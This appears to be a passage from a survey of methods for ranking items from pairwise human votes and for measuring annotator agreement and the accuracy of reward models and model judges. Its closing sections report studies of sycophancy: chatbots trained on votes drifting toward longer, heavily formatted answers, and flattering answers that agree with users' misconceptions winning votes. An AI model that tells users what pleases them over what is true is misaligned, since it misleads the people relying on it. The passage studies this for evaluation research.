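| Photos ranked | Bradley-Terry | PageRank | Random order | Youngest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.859 | 0.803 | 0.490 | about 0 |
| Women | 0.879 | 0.856 | 0.533 | about 0 |
| Men | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.475 | about 0 |

Bradley-Terry is the standard method for pairwise votes. PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages, is a general method for networks. Here each photo passes its score to the photos that beat it, so a win counts for more against a photo with a high score and few losses. The random order shows what a method would score without using the votes. The reversed order tests the measure, since a ranking with the youngest people first should score close to the minimum.

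Pavlichenko and Ustalov don't state what gain they used, but their scores fit a gain of age minus 10. When the photos are ranked youngest first, the top 100 all have a recorded age of 10, so each has a gain of 0. In a random order the average age is 40, which gives an average gain of 30, half the maximum of 60. If the gain were age itself, these two orders would score about 0.14 and 0.57.

On this inferred scale, Bradley-Terry's 0.859 corresponds to a recorded age of about 61.5, averaged over the top 100 with higher places counting for more. PageRank's 0.803 corresponds to about 58. A perfect method would average 70, because the dataset has 150 photos with that recorded age. NDCG@100 doesn't measure the order of the other 9,050 photos.

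Pavlichenko and Ustalov conclude that the results leave room for better methods. But some of the gap may come from wrong age records, which no ranking method can fix. If a method ranked photos perfectly by real age, but 10% of its top 100 had wrong recorded ages that averaged 40, it would score about 0.95. Ahnert and colleagues corrected the ages first for this reason.

Pavlichenko and Ustalov also report no particular difference in performance between photos of women and photos of men. But ranking each gender separately can't reveal a bias between them. If every worker saw women as five years younger than they are, the order within each gender would stay the same. The bias that Ahnert and colleagues found appears only when men and women are ranked together.

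### Two tests with opposite winners

The winner can also depend on the data. In *Learning from Crowds with Crowd-Kit*, Ustalov, Pavlichenko and Tseitlin (2024) introduced an open-source library of aggregation methods and compared ordinary Bradley-Terry with NoisyBT, a version that also models each worker. They tested both methods on face ages and on Chen and colleagues' 491 texts compared by reading difficulty, and scored the results by Spearman's rho.

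| Method | Face ages | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.737 | 0.246 |
| NoisyBT | 0.744 | 0.238 |
| Random order | −0.001 | −0.013 |

NoisyBT did slightly better than the other method on face ages and slightly worse on the reading data. The dataset mattered much more than the method, since both methods scored about three times as high on face ages as on the reading data.

Both gaps between the methods are small, and Ustalov and colleagues don't give margins of error. Across 491 texts, a correlation near 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.04, five times the gap between the methods. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this standard error suggests, because both methods use the same votes and probably share many errors. Repeating the test on random resamples of the votes would show how often each method does better.

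In the newest comparison on these two datasets, Shejole and colleagues also found a different winner on each. Their own method, BoRaEM, did best on face ages, while Crowd-BT did best on the reading data. BoRaEM assumes that poor workers have trouble mainly with close pairs, while Crowd-BT assumes they also get easy ones wrong.

### When wins and average scores disagree

Some rankings differ because a win counts the same however large it is. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) ranked nine programs that detect toxic comments, once by accuracy and once by Bradley-Terry. On each comment, the program whose score was closer to the correct answer of 0 or 1 won the comparison, with no human votes involved. The two rankings were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of −0.23.

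Levtsov and Ustalov traced the mismatch to programs that always answered exactly 0 or 1. Suppose program P is one of these and is right on 85% of comments, while program Q is right on 95% but always misses the correct answer by at least 0.1. Whenever P is right, it is closer to the correct answer than Q, so P wins 85% of the comparisons despite being less accurate. When they rounded all the answers to 0 or 1, the correlation with accuracy rose to 0.93, even though 88% of the comparisons became ties.

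They found a related problem with generated text when they added long random strings to 5% of a program's outputs. The program fell to near the bottom on measures that count how many edits the text needs, but its Bradley-Terry position barely changed, because each ruined output counted as one loss, the same as a narrow defeat. A chatbot that occasionally gives a disastrous answer could therefore keep a high place in a ranking based on votes.

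### Rankings within one age group

The weakest results on IMDB-WIKI-SbS come from ranking photos within a narrow range of ages. Pavlichenko and Ustalov tested six age groups separately and scored only the top ten photos in each.

| NDCG@10 by age group | Bradley-Terry | PageRank | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 0.358 | 0.352 | 0.507 |
| 20–30 | 0.461 | 0.682 | 0.501 |
| 30–40 | 0.622 | 0.528 | 0.547 |
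| 40–50 | 0.436 | 0.629 | 0.517 |
| 50–60 | 0.681 | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| 60–70 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.577 |

They write that the methods did worse than the random order, but this is true of only six of the twelve results. Averaged over the groups, Bradley-Terry scored 0.52, PageRank 0.58 and the random order 0.53, so the methods did about as well as random. Some of the low scores may be due to chance. The random scores suggest that the gain here is the number of years above the youngest age in the group. On that scale, ten photos drawn at random typically score about 0.11 above or below 0.5, so even 0.358 is not clearly worse than random.

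One of two possible reasons Pavlichenko and Ustalov give for the poor results is that people of similar age are harder to compare. That is surely true, but harder comparisons should move a method's scores closer to those of a random order, not below them.

The other is that the comparison graph within a group is not connected, so Bradley-Terry can't produce a meaningful ranking. A rough calculation makes this unlikely. Each group covers eleven ages and has 1,650 photos. Since workers judged 0.6% of all pairs, a photo has about ten comparisons with others in its group. The expected number of photos with none is about

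1,650 × e^(−9.9) ≈ 0.08

which means the graph was probably connected, or had at most a photo or two missing.

A connected graph is not enough for Bradley-Terry, however, because some photos may never have lost. Even if workers had flipped coins, about a dozen photos per group would be unbeaten:

1,650 × e^(−9.9/2) ≈ 12

Without regularization, the scores of unbeaten photos have no upper limit, so these photos could fill the top ten. But most of the unbeaten photos in the youngest group should show older teenagers, because workers can often tell a 20-year-old from a 10-year-old, and this would raise the method's score. PageRank also scored only 0.352 in this group, although it doesn't require a connected graph or a loss for every photo.

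Wrong age records could explain why both methods did badly in the youngest group. An adult recorded as a child would win nearly every comparison with real children. If 5% of the 1,650 photos showed adults, those roughly 80 photos would be more than enough to fill the top ten. As explained earlier, wrong records are probably most common at rare ages such as these, so the top ten would then have a lower average recorded age than a random selection. Bradley-Terry's score of 0.358 corresponds to an average of 13.6, compared with 15 for a random selection.

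In the oldest groups, people with wrong records would mostly be younger than the rest of the group, so they would fall to the bottom of the ranking, which NDCG@10 leaves out. Both methods scored higher on average in the three oldest groups than in the three youngest, but with only ten photos per score, this could also be luck.

Pavlichenko and Ustalov didn't test whether unbeaten photos or wrong records explain the result. Looking at the ten top-ranked photos in the youngest group would quickly show whether they are adults. A better test of the methods would rank all 9,150 photos together and then check the order within each group. Each photo's position would then depend on about 55 comparisons instead of ten. Calculating rho or tau over all 1,650 photos in a group would also make the result less sensitive to luck.

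### Predicting held-out votes

Researchers can also test a ranking without recorded ages. In *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample*, Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues (2024) treated IMDB-WIKI-SbS as having no objective order, because workers judged who looked older. They used 6,072 of its photos and 110,349 comparisons, held out 10% of the comparisons in each run, and measured how often the ranking contradicted them.

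They compared three kinds of model. One predicts a photo's score from features that software extracts from the image, another (TrueSkill) learns a separate score for each photo, and a hybrid does both. The feature-based model improved quickly and then stopped, because the features were enough for only a rough order. TrueSkill improved more slowly but kept improving, and the hybrid improved quickly without leveling off. A shorter test of a few thousand votes would therefore have made the feature-based model look better relative to TrueSkill.

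Adding new photos also changed how the models compared with each other. In another experiment, the models first learned from 3,000 photos, and the researchers added the remaining 3,072 after 10,000 comparisons. TrueSkill's error rose sharply because it had no information about the new photos. The hybrid's error rose moderately, and the feature-based model's error hardly rose at all.

Held-out error can't reach zero, as explained earlier, and it also understates the differences between rankings. Suppose each vote has a probability a of matching the true order, and a ranking has a share e of its pairs in the wrong order. If mistakes in the ranking are unrelated to mistakes in the votes,

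held-out error = e × a + (1 − e) × (1 − a)

If a is 80%, a perfect ranking has an error of 20%, a ranking with 10% of pairs in the wrong order has an error of 26%, and one with half its pairs in the wrong order has an error of 50%. Getting ten percentage points more of the pairs wrong therefore raises the error by only six points. The effect is even smaller for close pairs, where most ranking mistakes occur. If voters split 52% to 48%, putting the pair in the wrong order raises the expected error on that pair only from 48% to 52%.

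Bergström and colleagues say that, with enough held-out votes, the ranking with the lowest error on those votes will also be closest to the true order. This holds only if most voters choose the item that truly ranks higher, and a bias that voters share can prevent that.

They checked their approach on distorted copies of an image, where the correct order is known. Scoring by the known order gave similar results to scoring by held-out votes. But this is an easy case, because a majority of three workers gets 98.6% of such pairs right. The check doesn't show that the two measures would agree on political advertisements, where the study asked which ad was more negative toward an opponent.

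A method's score also depends on what it was designed to do. Some adaptive methods are designed to find the best items quickly and spend most of their comparisons on the leading candidates. Bergström and colleagues show that a method can be ideal for that purpose and still be arbitrarily bad at ordering the remaining items. In a simulation with 200 chest X-rays, one such method did poorly at ordering the full set by age. It might have scored much better if only the top of the ranking had counted.

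### Agreement with the full-data ranking

Another test is whether a ranking stays the same when the voters change. Aczel and colleagues used the full-data ranking as the reference for each dataset. They then drew raters at random, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and ranked the items again from those raters' votes. They did this 10,000 times for most datasets and recorded top-1 agreement, which is how often the same item came first, and Kendall's tau, which compares the whole order.

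Researchers tested BBQ, their model in which each rater either judges properly or answers at random, against Crowd-BT and Bayes-BT, a Bradley-Terry model that has a prior but doesn't estimate rater reliability. One study, funded by the evaluation company Mabyduck, where two of the researchers worked, compared 28 compression methods by asking people which of two compressed images looked more like the original. Fifty raters had passed tests of color vision and contrast and done training comparisons, while another 62 had not been screened in this way. The two groups made 2,012 and 2,062 comparisons.

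| Method | Screened, top-1 | Screened, tau | Unscreened, top-1 | Unscreened, tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-BT | 98.6% | 0.917 | 33.2% | 0.848 |
| Bayes-BT | 98.9% | 0.912 | 24.3% | 0.851 |
| BBQ | 99.8% | 0.913 | 61.9% | 0.856 |

With screened raters, BBQ was best at reproducing the winner (top-1 agreement), but Crowd-BT was best at reproducing the whole order (tau). With unscreened raters, BBQ led by a wide margin on top-1 agreement and by less than 0.01 on tau. Second place went to Crowd-BT on top-1 agreement and to Bayes-BT on tau.

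Top-1 agreement depends heavily on how close the leading items are. If two are nearly tied, replacing a few raters can change the winner while leaving the rest of the order almost intact. Every method will rank an item first when it is far ahead. In a dataset of votes on six chatbots, all three methods reproduced the winner every time, although their tau scores ranged from 0.957 to 0.974.

Screening made a larger difference than the choice of method. It raised top-1 agreement from 62% to nearly 100% for BBQ, and by at least 65 percentage points for the other two methods. The gains could be due to the selection of raters, the training they received, or both.

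However, a stable method scores well on agreement with the full-data ranking even when that ranking is wrong. A method that ignored the votes and listed the items alphabetically would have perfect top-1 agreement and a tau of 1. Real methods use the votes, but a bias that most raters share will appear in nearly every resample, as in the earlier example of bright photos. The resamples also overlap with the reference, since each includes about 63% of the original raters on average.

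The evidence on individual raters has a similar weakness. BBQ estimates a rater's reliability from how well their votes fit the ranking, so a positive correlation between estimated reliability and agreement with the final ranking is expected even if the ranking is wrong. Aczel and colleagues report correlations of 0.55 among screened raters and 0.72 among unscreened ones.

Aczel and colleagues also had one check that didn't depend on the votes. When the original image was among the items, it should have ranked first, since no compressed copy can be more faithful to it. Only BBQ ranked it first. One item's position is weak evidence about the rest of the ranking, but unlike the agreement scores, this result is evidence that BBQ was correct as well as consistent.

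## How often people agree, and what that means for scoring models

Several datasets of votes on language-model answers, unlike IMDB-WIKI-SbS, have more than one vote per pair, and the voters often disagree. A reward model learns from votes to predict which of two outputs people prefer, and developers use its predictions to train chatbots. Researchers test reward models and model judges by checking how often they pick the output a person chose. Even a model that always picks the majority's choice will miss some votes when people disagree, so an accuracy of 75% could be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how much they disagree.

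### Correcting for chance

The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two people make the same choice. It is hard to interpret alone because some agreement happens by luck. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two people who each use the same one of two labels 95% of the time. By chance alone they would agree on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²), so a rate of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

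Cohen's kappa removes this effect:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa is (A − C)/(1 − C), where A is the observed agreement rate and C is the rate expected by chance. If two people choose between two answers and each person picks each side half the time, C is 50%. An agreement rate of 73% then gives a kappa of 0.23/0.50, or 0.46.

Ties complicate measures of agreement because when one person chooses a tie and the other chooses an answer, they disagree less than if they had chosen opposite answers. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) counts this milder disagreement as half a match. Suppose two people each choose the left answer on 40% of pairs, the right one on 40%, and a tie on 20%. Chance agreement is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04, or 36%, so if they give the same verdict on 60% of pairs, kappa is 0.38. If only one of them chooses a tie on another 30% of pairs,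 and they choose opposite answers on the remaining 10%, counting half matches raises observed agreement to 75% and chance agreement to 52%, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.48.

Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Unlike Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of voters and pairs that some of them skipped. Haldar and Hockenmaier give 0.8 as the usual threshold for good agreement, and votes on language-model answers rarely come close to it.

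### Agreement in the early preference datasets

In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), paid labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts and agreed with each other on 72% of pairs in the training data. The researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time on one set of pairs, so knowing exactly what the project wanted didn't produce much more agreement. Their agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same model, to about 80% on the easiest, where one was written by a person.

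*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, reports 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced its training data. These labelers had passed a screening test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the test partly selected people who agreed with the researchers. A second group, who took no such test, agreed with each other more often (77.3%). The two groups may have judged pairs of different difficulty, but there is no sign that screening increased agreement among labelers.

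*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that agreement rates in earlier work usually range from 60% to 75%, citing Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, among others.

For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. On answers to the opening questions, two people agreed 81% of the time when the researchers left out ties, and 63% when they included them. Part of the drop comes from having a third option, which lowers chance agreement from 50% to about 33%. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also falls, from 0.62 to about 0.45, so people differ over when to call a tie as well as over which answer is better.

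### Newer votes, from three people per pair to 25

More recent figures are not much higher. Jin and colleagues had three PhD students compare answers to 300 Chinese prompts, and any two of the students agreed on 77% to 80% of the comparisons. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 for agreement among three raters who all judged the same 400 pairs of replies to people with dementia.

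Casu and colleagues (November 2026) had six people judge 120 pairs of answers. They dropped one annotator who agreed with the other five less than those five agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56). The remaining five had an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of the disagreements between two of them, one called a tie and the other chose an answer. When both chose an answer, their average kappa was 0.68.

These coefficients probably overstate agreement. The answers came from six models, and Casu and colleagues recorded each verdict as the model whose answer won. With six models and a tie as possible labels, chance agreement is about 15%. But annotators had only three options for each pair, the two answers or a tie, which makes chance agreement about 35%. If 0.56 is the share of identical verdicts, as the other figures suggest, the more usual coding by first answer, second answer or tie would give a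 coefficient of about 0.32. In that case, when two annotators both chose an answer rather than a tie, they agreed about 74% of the time, much like OpenAI's labelers in 2020.

The most detailed picture of disagreement on single pairs comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, who collected 25 votes on each of 500 pairs. The prompts were open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They measured disagreement on a pair as

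1 − (votes for the more popular answer + half the ties) / all votes

If 12 people prefer one answer, 8 prefer the other and 5 call a tie, with each tie counted as half a vote for each answer, the disagreement is 1 − 14.5/25, or 0.42, close to the maximum of 0.5. Voters were divided on many pairs, and on some their votes were spread almost evenly over all the options. Jiang and colleagues chose prompts with no single right answer, so people would presumably agree more about answers to factual questions.

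### The accuracy ceiling

The accuracy ceiling is the highest accuracy that any predictor can reach against votes on which people disagree. It can be estimated from the agreement rate. Suppose that on every pair a share p of people prefers the more popular answer. Two people agree if both choose that answer or both choose the other one, so

A = p² + (1 − p)²

A predictor does best by always choosing the more popular answer, and it is then right with probability p. Solving for p gives

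p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 73% therefore implies a ceiling of about 84%, and a rate of 63% implies about 76%.

These figures are upper limits, because real pairs vary in difficulty. Suppose people are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. Two people will agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which is again 73%. The best predictor will be right equally often, so the highest possible accuracy is 73% instead of 84%.

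All other cases fall between these two. For each pair, let d be the gap between the two answers' vote shares, from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. The agreement rate is (1 + the average of d²)/2, and the ceiling is (1 + the average of d)/2. The ceiling has an upper limit because the average of d² is never less than the square of the average of d. It can't be lower than the agreement rate because d² is never more than d.

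| Agreement rate | Example | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | Near the bottom of the usual range | 63% to 76% |
| 73% | OpenAI researchers comparing summaries | 73% to 84% |
| 81% | MT-Bench without ties | 81% to 89% |

Extra votes can show where in the range a dataset falls. In the 2020 summary data, one labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. If every pair were equally divisive, agreement should rise to 78%. If people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the majority would agree with the researchers no more often than one labeler does. The actual gain is close to the first case, which suggests a ceiling a little above 80%. This is a rough estimate because the researchers give no margin of error for the gain.

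The calculation assumes two options and independent votes, and it applies only to predicting the vote of a person picked at random. A model may do better if it is given information about the voter or is scored against the majority vote.

### Reward models and model judges against the votes

A reward model scores each output, and it is right about a pair if it scores the person's choice higher. A model judge usually compares the two outputs directly and picks a winner or declares a tie. It can also score each output separately, and researchers then compare the scores.

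Casu and colleagues used separate scores to compare six model judges with their five annotators. The table shows the weighted kappa between each judge's verdicts and people's, and how often each judge gave the same verdict when asked again about pairs from other datasets.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Same verdict when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | 0.32 | 97% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.30 | 96% |
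| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.30 | 81% |
| Mercury-2 | 0.27 | 93% |
| LLaDA-2.1-flash | 0.22 | 91% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.21 | 90% |

When Casu and colleagues scored each annotator against the other four in the same way, the scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.41 and averaged 0.34. The top judge's score is within that range, and Casu and colleagues conclude that the annotators' disagreement "sets the ceiling on this task". But a ceiling is normally higher than the agreement between two people, so a better judge could still score above 0.34. The judges' standard errors are between 0.04 and 0.06, so the order of the top four could easily be due to chance. None of the six judges is among the strongest current models.

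Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with people about as well as the leading models did, but it repeated its verdicts much less often. Haldar and Hockenmaier found worse inconsistency in older models on MT-Bench, where Qwen 3, the most consistent of three judges, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of comparisons. Taking the majority verdict from several runs removes some of this noise. On a separate test of whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources, majority voting raised the accuracy of all three judges by one to three percentage points.

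*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests whether models can predict what one particular person wants. People recruited through Prolific compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Because only the participant could judge such a pair, agreement between people couldn't be measured. Instead, ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had originally called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

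The researchers therefore tested models only on the 291 pairs with a strong preference. A reward model trained on other participants' choices predicted the preferred answer in 72.8% of them. A model judge with no such training got 59.6%, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%, close to the score from always choosing the more popular type of answer. If each person's choices vary from day to day the way votes vary between people, the 74% repeat rate implies a ceiling on accuracy between 74% and 85%. The new reward model could be almost at that ceiling or more than ten points below it. The repeat rate comes from only 46 repeated judgments of strong preferences, so its standard error is about six points.

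Some benchmarks give no way to estimate the ceiling on model accuracy. *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to predict human verdicts on 1,242 pairs of answers. For each of five criteria, annotators chose whether A was better, B was better, both were good or both were bad. The winning team averaged 57% accuracy, compared with 25% for random answers. It reached 94% on safety but only 39% on overall quality, where a simple baseline got 50%. The safety score may be high only because most pairs contained no harmful answer, so "both good" was nearly always correct. The number of tasks per annotator suggests that each pair got about one vote. If so, there is no way to tell how much of the 61% error on overall quality is due to disagreement among people.

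Another way to get labels is to create the difference in quality deliberately. For *PADMÉ*, a benchmark for models that evaluate AI agents, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) told a customer-service agent to carry out a task well, adequately or badly by a criterion such as friendliness. In each pair, the run where the agent was told to perform better counts as the winner. On 150 pairs, these labels matched the majority of three people 73% of the time. They then used two language models to filter out pairs where the models disagreed with the label, which left 104 pairs and raised the match to 85%.

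An evaluator that always agreed with the human majority would therefore score about 85% on the filtered pairs, and one that scored 95% would have to reproduce errors in the labels. The filter may also favor evaluators that resemble the two models used for filtering, because it removes pairs those models got wrong.

### Agreeing with people as often as they agree with each other

Developers often justify model judges by saying that a judge agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. The MT-Bench study made this argument for GPT-4, which agreed with people on 85% of pairs without ties, while two people agreed with each other on 81%. This is good evidence that GPT-4 picked up much of what people liked, but not that it was a better judge than a person. A person sometimes sides with the minority, so a model that always predicts the popular choice will agree with people at least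 as often as they agree with each other.

The 85% also leaves out pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. GPT-4 judged each pair once in each order, and the researchers counted a changed verdict as a tie. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 63% of the time.

A judge looks even better when compared with a majority, because a majority is steadier than a single vote. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, the model judge matched the majority of three raters on 81% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.64, higher than the 0.52 among the raters. Suppose two people agree 73% of the time and every pair divides people equally. A fourth person with the same habits would match the majority of the other three 79% of the time, and a perfect predictor would match it 93% of the time. To find out whether a judge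 does better than a person, researchers need to score both against the same votes, leaving the person's own vote out of the majority.

Judges with equal agreement rates can also make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose chatbot X gives the better answer on 60% of questions and chatbot Y on 40%. People choose the better answer 80% of the time, and their mistakes are random, so X wins 56% of their votes. A model judge is also right on 80% of questions, but all its mistakes are on questions where X's answer was better and shorter. X then wins only 40% of its verdicts, which reverses the ranking.

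*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives evidence of such one-sided mistakes, since the model judge and the existing reward models chose the personalized answer much more often than the users did. Using several judges may not help if they share a bias. In Jin and colleagues' data, the six model judges agreed with each other on 90% to 96% of pairs, while the three people agreed on at most 80%. Two of the three people agreed with every model more often than with either other person.

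The agreement rate also depends on which pairs researchers choose. GPT-4 agreed with people 70% of the time when two chatbots were about equally good and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. A judge validated on easy pairs may therefore be unreliable for comparing two strong models.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on their pairs with 25 votes. The scores of reward models and model judges correlated less with human opinion when two answers were similar in quality or when voters disagreed. Part of the decline is statistical, because when answers differ little, random variation in the votes accounts for more of the measured difference between them, which lowers the correlation. But developers most need a dependable judge for these same pairs.

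### Error or taste

Researchers disagree about whether a minority vote is a mistake to average away or a real preference to keep. The agreement rate can be the same in both cases. Suppose 70% of people always prefer the short answer and 30% always prefer the long one. Two randomly chosen people will agree 58% of the time. They will also agree 58% of the time if everyone is unsure and has a 70% chance of picking the short answer each time. A model that knows who is voting can always be right in the first case, but no model can be right more than 70% of the time in the second. The two cases can be told apart only by asking the same person the same question again, because people would repeat their choice every time in the first case and 58% of the time in the second.

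Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diverging Preferences* that annotators often disagree because their tastes differ. They studied two datasets with at least three annotators per pair and counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them felt strongly. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. They then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded likely causes, often more than one per pair. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and unclear prompts in about a fifth of each. Errors in the answers, which some annotators might have missed, appeared in only 14% and 24%, respectively.

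However, Zhang and colleagues assigned these causes themselves. Two answers usually differ in length, so a careless vote can look like a preference for short answers. Zhang and colleagues also compared votes from different annotators, not repeated votes from the same annotator.

Other evidence points to error as a cause of disagreement. When OpenAI's researchers discussed pairs of summaries, their agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that many of their differences came from missed details. But people may also give way in a discussion even when they weren't wrong. In the MT-Bench study, people who disagreed with GPT-4 and then saw its reasons called its verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

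The kappas from the 2016 WMT translation contest, described earlier, provide a more direct test. Kappa was 0.357 between judges and 0.529 for a single judge's repeated verdicts. If judges had differed only in taste, the second figure would have been close to 1. About three-quarters of the shortfall from perfect agreement therefore came from people contradicting themselves, and the rest from lasting differences between them. Taste probably matters more for chatbot answers than for translations, which have to be faithful to a source text. Still, the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* failed to repeat their choice about a third of the time, even though they were judging answers to their own questions.

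Zhang and colleagues showed a problem with treating differences in taste as error. They trained reward models on the majority vote for each pair, and the models were about as confident on divided pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. A chatbot trained with such a model learns to satisfy one side of the disagreement. They proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, and it was considerably better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones.

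Removing disagreement from the data can also remove useful examples. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that people agree most when one text is plainly better, so a dataset selected for high agreement may teach a model only obvious distinctions. Consistent with this, OpenAI found in its work on summaries that leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model, and that votes cast with low confidence were still worth including.

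## Experiments on what sways a vote and on who is answering

Two voters can agree because they respond to the same superficial feature, such as a confident tone or a neat list. Researchers can't detect this from agreement rates, so they change one feature of an answer, keep the rest as similar as possible, and see whether people's judgments change. They also put the same question to different groups, such as crowd workers and experts.

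### Confident answers hide their errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer requests either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Workers from Prolific, who couldn't see these instructions, marked the errors in each answer. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows how often the workers and the researchers found a factual error, excluding answers that refused the request.

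| Tone of the answer | Workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Workers found the fewest errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages appear to be based on only 50 to 60 answers per tone, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. The gap between the workers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% for confident answers is much too large to be chance. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks aren't strictly unbiased, since they knew what the experiment was about.

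Lack of time to check facts is a likelier cause of the missed errors than inattention. In a related experiment, workers rated answers that belonged to a different request below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time, which suggests they were paying attention. The instructions told workers to use Wikipedia or Google, but the job paid £0.60 per pair and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes reading a request and two answers and checking each answer for seven kinds of error. That is enough time to notice that an answer is off topic or sounds confident, but not to look up every claim.

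Overall ratings showed a similar pattern. A separate group scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Confidence and quality scores correlated at 0.68. Good answers may simply sound more confident, but the models' instructions also affected the scores. Answers from models told to be confident scored slightly higher than normal ones, and answers from models told to be cautious scored lowest, partly because refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% under that instruction.

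Adding workers wouldn't have solved the problem. Four workers had already marked each answer, and the researchers used the most common mark. Suppose each worker independently has a 30% chance of noticing a false claim. A majority of five workers would flag it only 16% of the time, so majority voting would miss more errors than a single worker. Counting an error whenever at least one of the five flags it would catch 83% of false claims, but would also include every false alarm.

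### Length and formatting

Longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win votes, but they may also be better answers. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people choose between two anonymous chatbots. They measured each feature in standard deviations, based on how much the two answers in a pair typically differ. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its opponent had 27% higher odds of winning. The increase fell to 19% after they accounted for lists, headers and other formatting, and to 11% after they added length and language.

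These effects are modest. An 11% increase in the odds turns an even match into a 52.6% chance of winning. A one-unit increase in length raised the odds by 8%, and a one-unit increase in vocabulary variety raised them by 17%. All of these estimates account for which chatbot wrote the answer, but not for whether that answer was correct or complete.

To separate style from content, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority vote was taken as the human preference. Across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the version with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while reward models were more likely to choose it (0.36).

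Lists were an exception. Reward models preferred the list version in 89.5% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15%, which suggests that people also chose the list in roughly three-quarters of pairs or more. In a sample of ordinary preference data, where content also varies, annotators chose the answer with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had one.

The difference between the two kinds of evidence matters most for length. Padding a short answer with redundant phrases adds no information, but long answers in everyday use often contain more information than short ones. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until answers became repetitive. When people prefer long answers in ordinary votes, part of the reason is therefore the extra content.

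Small preferences can grow when developers train a chatbot on the votes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a reward model trained on English-language votes that favored longer answers. A chatbot trained with it wrote substantially longer answers than those in the reward model's training data, with more headers, bold text and lists. Another chatbot, trained with a reward model based on multilingual data, wrote slightly shorter answers than before.

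### Flattery works better on the person being flattered

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published dataset of crowd workers' votes. They had GPT-4 label the pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then estimated how each feature affected the vote. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, and voters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

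Researchers used 266 common misconceptions to test whether crowd workers prefer truth to flattery. Five workers, without internet access, compared an answer that agreed with the misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. The flattering answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a preference model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. Workers usually chose the truthful answer, but did so less reliably on harder misconceptions. This fits the explanation for the effect of confident tone, that people rely more on how an answer reads when they don't know the facts.

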